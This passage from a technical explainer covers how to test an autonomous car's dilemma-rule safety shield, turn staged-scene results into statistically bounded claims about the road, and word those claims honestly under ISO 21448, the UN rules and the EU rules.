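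### How a pair can mislead

Edited images may not resemble the images a network was trained on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a test in which an image model added fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. If a network does not respond to an added cyclist, it may be insensitive to cyclists in general or only to edited ones.

Yang and colleagues used two checks for such problems. First, they ran a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5 per cent of the images from which they had erased her. Second, they retouched patches of empty road, which changed nothing relevant. The retouching moved the plans 5 to 17 per cent as much as erasing the pedestrian did. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a similar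 control for text, comparing each edit that changes the meaning of a network's stated reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

A simulator raises the same doubt about the whole scene. A network trained on real images might fail in CARLA only because simulated images look different from the ones it was trained on. Robustness in CARLA may therefore not be necessary for robustness on real roads, although Gerstenecker and colleagues write that it is. They also write that it is not sufficient, and they are right about that. A network trained in simulation can also fail on real images. When Yang and colleagues gave real images to SimLingo, which learned to drive in CARLA, the pedestrian's presence in the image moved its plan towards her more often than away from her. They attribute part of this to the switch from simulated to real images.

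A builder can test a simulator by reconstructing a real drive unchanged and comparing the network's plan with its plan from the original recording. If the two differ by more than an edit typically changes the plan, the edited versions are not reliable evidence. The builder should also stage some pairs on a closed track, with a dummy pedestrian in each coat. Motional's team made a physical pair by removing the traffic cone, and the car still stopped.

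An edit can also change two facts at once. Replacing an adult with a child makes the pedestrian shorter, so a parked car may hide the child for longer. Yang and colleagues darkened images to resemble night and found that this moved every policy's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did. Darkening also hid the pedestrian from their detector in about 10 per cent of images, but lighting still had the larger effect when they counted only the edits that the detector had verified. Lighting is somewhat relevant, because a careful driver might slow down at night, but three of the six policies planned to drive faster in the darkened images.

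Written scenes have the same weakness. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added personal characteristics to 3,157 descriptions of pedestrians about to cross, then asked general-purpose language models whether the car should stop. One model, Qwen-3, stopped for only 10 per cent of pedestrians described as paralysed. Some of this may be bias, but the word "paralysed" also makes it less plausible that the person is about to walk across. Qwen-3 also stopped significantly less often for women than for men, which can't be explained in the same way.

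To find an unintended second difference, a builder can compare every variable in the two versions of a scenario, including when the pedestrian first becomes visible. If two facts are hard to separate, such as age and height, the builder can add another pair that changes only the unwanted one, such as a tall adult and a short adult.

Other road users can spoil a pair by reacting to the edit. Suppose an oncoming driver stops for a pedestrian in a light coat but not for one in a dark coat. Traffic in the oncoming lane then differs between the versions, and the rulebook may require different actions. The builder should compare the recorded movements of other road users until the car's output first differs. If their movements differ before then, the pair tests more than the coat. Later differences are expected because they are reacting to the car.

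Replaying fixed traffic avoids this problem, but a following lorry will then not brake when the car does. According to Guan and colleagues, a test measures different properties depending on whether it uses recorded inputs, traffic that does not react, or full interaction. Fixed traffic is suitable for comparing the car's first response to a changed fact, but judging what happens afterwards requires reactive traffic.

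Finally, the shield's builders may choose scenes that it handles well, even without meaning to. If they designed it around cyclists in daylight, they will probably think of cyclists in daylight when they write the tests. The shield will then comply with the rule more often on their pairs of scenes than on pairs written by someone who has not seen its design. The builders should freeze the shield before outsiders reveal their scenes, and record every scene that anyone discards.

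Writing down the expected results beforehand also helps, because a builder who chose the predictions afterwards could leave out the ones that failed. Yang and colleagues fixed seven predictions from images recorded in Boston before they calculated any results for Singapore. Three of the predictions failed, and the published results include them.

Even when independent authors write the 200 scenes, the 97 per cent compliance rate applies only to those scenes. If a quarter of them take place in rain at dusk but only a twentieth of real encounters do, the rate on the road could be quite different.

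## Turning test results into a claim about the road

To turn a compliance rate from staged scenes into a claim about the road, a builder has to allow for chance variation in the sample and for differences between staged and real scenes. The builder also has to separate what needs testing from what already follows from the shield's design.

### Splitting the sentence

"The car obeys the dilemma rule" combines one structural guarantee with three statistical claims. The structural guarantee is that whenever the shield registers a dilemma, it commands a manoeuvre that the rule allows. The statistical claims are about how often something goes wrong:

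- m is the share of dilemmas that the shield fails to register in time.
- r is the share of registered dilemmas in which it ranks the manoeuvres wrongly, for instance because its harm model is inaccurate.
- e is the share of commands that the car fails to carry out, for instance because the brakes respond late.

The rate at which the car breaks the rule is then at most the sum:

P(rule broken) ≤ m + r + e

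Adding the failure rates never understates the total failure rate, even if the failures are related, for example because rain both hides the cyclist and weakens the brakes. Multiplying the rates would require the failures to be independent.

If the rule is to brake fully and stay in lane, the shield has nothing to rank, so r disappears. A builder who uses a harm model instead has to test its rankings against something better, such as a slower and more detailed crash simulation, which may also be wrong.

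### What a run of passes proves

If a car breaks the rule in a proportion p of dilemmas, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. After 300 passes, a tester can therefore rule out failure rates above 1.0 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the highest rate still compatible with n passes is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

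If there was one failure, the tester instead finds the failure rate at which the chance of at most one failure is 5 per cent.

| Independent tests | Failures | Highest failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The 95 per cent describes the method. A tester who always calculates bounds this way will set the bound too low at most one time in 20.

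The same calculation appears in an annex to ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian. The annex applies it to distance, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its average distance between failures is acceptable, a car has to drive about three times the minimum acceptable average without a failure.

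They also warn that a tester cannot extend such a test after a failure. Suppose a builder plans 300 tests, sees one failure and carries on to 473, the number at which one failure would normally support a bound of 1 per cent. A car that fails 1 per cent of the time can now pass with either no failures in 300 tests or one in 473, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.5 per cent. The builder has to choose the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance, or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

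### Adding up one case

A builder with three separate bounds needs all of them to hold. The simplest way to have 95 per cent confidence that they do is to divide the 5 per cent chance of error by three and calculate each bound at 98.3 per cent confidence. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning when it splits a hazard into two parts. If the chances of error for the two parts are α₁ and α₂, the confidence in the combined result is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂).

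Here is an invented set of results for the car on the two-way street:

| What the builder tested | Tests | Failures | Highest failure rate, 98.3% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the dilemma in time | 3,000 | 3 | 0.31% |
| Ranking the manoeuvres | 1,000 | 0 | 0.41% |
| Carrying out the command | 2,000 | 0 | 0.20% |
| Sum | | | 0.92% |

With 95 per cent confidence, the car breaks the rule in at most 0.92 per cent of dilemmas like those tested. The ranking never failed a test, but it contributes most to this bound because the builder tested it least. The easiest way to lower the bound would therefore be to run more ranking tests.

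About 320 passed tests of the complete car would give the same bound as 6,000 tests of the parts. Splitting the claim is still useful because tests of the parts can be much cheaper. Engineers can check detection on recordings, ranking on a computer and braking on an empty track, and if a test fails, they know what to repair. They should also run some tests of the complete car, because the parts may fail in combination, for instance when slow detection leaves too little time for ranking.

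Engineers may not be able to work out which part caused a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends treating such records cautiously. If two failures are of unknown type, the assessor calculates the confidence for every way of dividing them between the types and reports the lowest value.

### Intervals for a published result

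A reader can calculate similar bounds for the guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* from its collision rates on the unfamiliar routes. The guard was run on 100 of these routes with three random seeds each (a seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices), so each rate can be converted into a count out of 300 runs. The 95 per cent intervals in brackets below are calculated as if all 300 runs were independent.

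| Collision with | Runs without guard | Runs with guard | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 19 (4.1–9.7%) | 9 (1.6–5.6%) | 3.3 (0.0 to 6.7) |
| Vehicle | 14 (2.8–7.7%) | 10 (1.8–6.0%) | 1.3 (−1.8 to 4.5) |
| Fixed scenery | 45 (11.4–19.5%) | 23 (5.2–11.2%) | 7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) |

The evidence of improvement is good for fixed scenery and borderline for pedestrians. For vehicles, the results are compatible with an improvement, no effect or a slight deterioration. The abstract's "up to 53%" is the relative reduction in pedestrian collisions, which is uncertain because it is based on 28 collisions in total.

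These intervals are probably too narrow. A new seed may change the traffic slightly, but the road, the hazard and its position stay the same. A car that hits the pedestrian on one run of a route is therefore more likely to hit her on the next. Statisticians describe this similarity by a correlation ρ, and with three runs per route the effective number of independent runs is

300 / (1 + 2ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 150 independent runs, and the interval for pedestrians widens to between −1.4 and 8.1 points. If the three runs on a route always end the same way, the 300 runs are equivalent to only 100 independent runs. For a car that passed all 300, the upper bound on its failure rate would then rise from 1.0 to 3.0 per cent.

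Both versions drove the same routes, so the comparison could also be more precise than the table suggests. With the result for each route, a reader could compare the two versions in matched pairs, as in the test with the light and dark coats.

A claim about a rule for pedestrians should report collisions as a share of encounters with pedestrians, rather than of all runs. Nine collisions in 300 runs is 3 per cent of runs, but if a pedestrian crossed the car's path in only 60 of them, it would be 15 per cent of encounters.

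### From staged scenes to road frequencies

All these bounds describe the mix of scenes that the builder tested. Suppose the builder stages 2,000 dilemmas in dry daylight, with 4 failures, and 1,000 in rain at dusk, with 20 failures. The overall failure rate is 0.8 per cent, but that figure depends on the builder's decision to stage a third of the scenes in rain at dusk. To estimate the rate on the road, the builder weights each condition by its share of real dilemmas:

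rate on the road = (share in dry daylight × 0.2%) + (share in rain at dusk × 2.0%)

If 5 per cent of dilemmas occur in rain at dusk and the rest in dry daylight, the rate is 0.29 per cent. If 20 per cent occur in rain at dusk, it is 0.56 per cent. The weights have to be shares of dilemmas, not of driving time, because wet roads lengthen the stopping distance and an hour of driving in the rain may therefore produce more dilemmas than an hour in the dry.

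In rare-event sampling, testers simulate dangerous scenes more often than they occur on the road, because a simulator that drew scenes at their natural frequency would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. To correct for this afterwards, they count each failure as p/q of a failure, where p is the scene's probability on the road and q is its probability in the simulator.

For example, a child might run out between two vans in one of every 10,000 encounters on the road, while the simulator stages this in one of every 10. Each failure in this situation then counts as 0.001 of a failure. Five such failures in 1,000 runs add five failures per million encounters to the estimated rate. But if the true frequency on the road is one in 2,000, that contribution is five times too low. Running the simulator for longer does not correct the error, because the road frequency, p, has to be measured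 on real streets.

A scene that nobody thought to simulate has no weight. ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence about unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones, and its recommended methods include exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance and found that each had gaps and none could fully replace road driving. They gave routes chosen for their many hazards the lowest of three validity ratings, though they described the ratings as subjective. Their conclusion about road driving goes against the interest of their funder, Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests.

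### Why mileage alone is not enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examines how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate that an autonomous vehicle is reliable. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) cites it to support the view that road testing cannot feasibly show that a car meets extreme safety requirements.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, on approving fully automated vehicles, suggests an acceptable rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this rate, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death.

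The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove ten hours a day, together they would drive 30 million hours in just over a year. But the cars belong to different companies and run different software, and each company is likely to change its software during the year.

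Even 30 million hours of driving would be weak evidence about a dilemma rule. With trips of 15 minutes and one dilemma per million trips, the cars would meet about 120 dilemmas. If reviewers found all of them and the car had obeyed the rule each time, the upper bound on the rate of violations would be 2.5 per cent. A builder can get a tighter bound from 300 staged dilemmas if the car obeys the rule in all of them.

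Road driving is more useful for measuring how often dilemmas occur. ISO 21448 allows a builder to multiply the frequency of a triggering situation by the chance of failure in that situation. Suppose reviewers find 20 dilemmas in 100 million km of recorded driving, and the car obeys the rule in all 300 staged ones. With 97.5 per cent confidence in each bound, there are at most 0.31 dilemmas per million km, and the car breaks the rule in at most 1.2 per cent of them. Multiplying these bounds gives at most one violation in about 265 million km, with 95 per cent confidence overall.

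The fleet would need to drive about 790 million km without a violation to show the same thing from road driving alone. Waymo's reported total in 2026 was just over 200 million driverless miles, or about 320 million km.

The shortcut works only if the staged dilemmas resemble the real ones and the reviewers search the recordings for dilemmas without relying on the shield's log.

### When the evidence expires

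The structural guarantee still holds after the policy is retrained, but the test results may not, even if the shield's software stays the same. The new policy may drive faster past parked vans or closer to cyclists, so that the car meets different dilemmas and has less time to detect them.

| Change | Structural guarantee | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Holds | Retest registering and ranking on the new mix of dilemmas; check braking at any new speeds |
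| New city or season | Holds | Recalculate the weights and test unfamiliar conditions |
| New or moved sensor | Holds | Retest registering, and ranking if it uses the sensor's data |
| New brakes or tyres | Holds, if the model of the car is still correct | Retest how the car carries out commands |
| Edited rule or shield code | Needs a new proof and inspection | Retest whatever the edit affects |

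If the shield uses detections from the policy's own network, retraining that network also changes the shield's inputs, so all the earlier results for registering dilemmas are out of date.

Discarding all the old evidence after every change would be expensive. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to keep some of it. An assessor states a few beliefs, such as being 90 per cent sure that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. A program then finds the lowest confidence given by any starting assumption that fits those beliefs.

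In one example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the claim is that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The assessor's initial beliefs matter more here than the tests. They start out 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, whereas 200 passes alone would only show that it is below about 150 in 10,000. The example also goes from harder conditions to easier ones. A builder who tested in summer and wants to drive in winter has no good reason to assume that winter conditions are as easy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the extension to software updates for later work.

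### A better policy behind the same monitor

A shield that catches three-quarters of a policy's mistakes may not catch three-quarters of those made by an improved policy. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator, using five versions of an end-to-end controller saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning. A separate monitor detected obstacles with lidar and braked.

Each version first drove 2,400 set-ups without the monitor, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each run ended in a crash or at the destination. The runs were then replayed with the monitor, which could brake in the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions, which crashed least on average without the monitor.

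| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version drove clearly better than the second on its own, but with the monitor added it crashed more often than the second at every level of traffic. Extra training had taught the controller to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could also prevent, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the coverage measured on the second would have underestimated the crash rate of the car with the monitor by 39 per cent.

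The fall in coverage is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in final crash rates is less certain, especially in normal traffic, where it is only 0.005 per km, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. Without the monitor, all the versions crashed about once every one to three kilometres, far more often than any car on the road. In the replays, the monitor could not cause a crash by braking unnecessarily. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

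A later result fits the same pattern: *AutoAgent0* helped the strongest of its three driving networks least, though shared perception may also explain that.

A dilemma rule is less susceptible to this effect than an ordinary braking monitor, because the shield selects the manoeuvre regardless of the policy's output. But the policy still influences which dilemmas arise. If retraining removes dilemmas in which the pedestrian was easy to see, the shield will fail to detect a larger share of the remaining dilemmas. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller.

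### What standards and regulators require

As of October 2026, the main standards and regulations require an argument supported by evidence, but let the manufacturer set most of the numbers. Under ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer sets an acceptable level of risk for each hazardous behaviour and turns it into test targets. The manufacturer then shows that the tests cover the relevant scenarios, and checks its risk estimate against road data after release. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, encourages using operating experience to support safety claims, according to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues.

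A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald reports that UN officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Countries that apply the rules under the older treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer treaty, which has no mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

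The UN rules require a safety case, a document that links claims to evidence through explicit arguments. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the vote, explains that the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and monitoring continues once the cars are in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Proposed guidance would let manufacturers choose how to apply the comparison with a human driver, provided they explain their choice. A builder could include the split claim about the dilemma rule as one branch of the safety case.

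The EU regulation is more specific about dilemmas. The original 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids prioritizing the protection of people inside the car over that of people outside. It sets no failure rate for either requirement.

It does set a minimum speed reduction for a scene like the one on the two-way street. If a pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction and the car cannot avoid a collision, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In a test with the pedestrian 10 m ahead, the car on the street would slow from 50 to 32 km/h, a reduction of 18 km/h, and narrowly fail. From 45 km/h it would slow to 22 km/h and pass.

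The regulation also requires two records that support a statistical claim. Manufacturers have to report the uncertainty of their test results, which a confidence bound expresses directly. The car has to store the software version with each recorded event, so investigators can connect a failure to the release the manufacturer tested.

### Wording the claim

A company with the results in the worked case might be tempted to write:

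> Our shield is mathematically proven, and the car obeys the dilemma rule on the road 99.9 per cent of the time.

The figure comes from the 3 failures in 3,000 detection tests. It excludes failures in ranking and braking, includes no margin for sampling error and applies results from staged scenes directly to the road. "Mathematically proven" is true only of the step from a registered dilemma to a permitted command, but a reader will probably apply it to the whole sentence. The claim also doesn't specify a software version, so the company could keep using it after retraining the policy.

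The same evidence supports this version:

Whenever the shield detects a dilemma, it commands a manoeuvre that the published rule allows, whatever the driving policy proposes. In tests of release 12, the shield missed 3 of 3,000 staged dilemmas and ranked the manoeuvres correctly in all 1,000 ranking tests, and the car carried out all 2,000 test commands. With 95 per cent confidence, release 12 breaks the rule in at most 0.92 per cent of dilemmas drawn from the listed mix of streets, weather and speeds. This figure does not apply to other releases, sensors or areas.

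The company should publish the claim with a list of the scenes, including any it discarded, and explain how it judged a ranking to be correct. If it has measured how often each condition occurs in real dilemmas, it can also give a figure for the road, weighted by those frequencies. For an advertisement, a shorter version would still be accurate: "In staged dilemmas, we estimate that this release breaks its rule less than once in 100 times."
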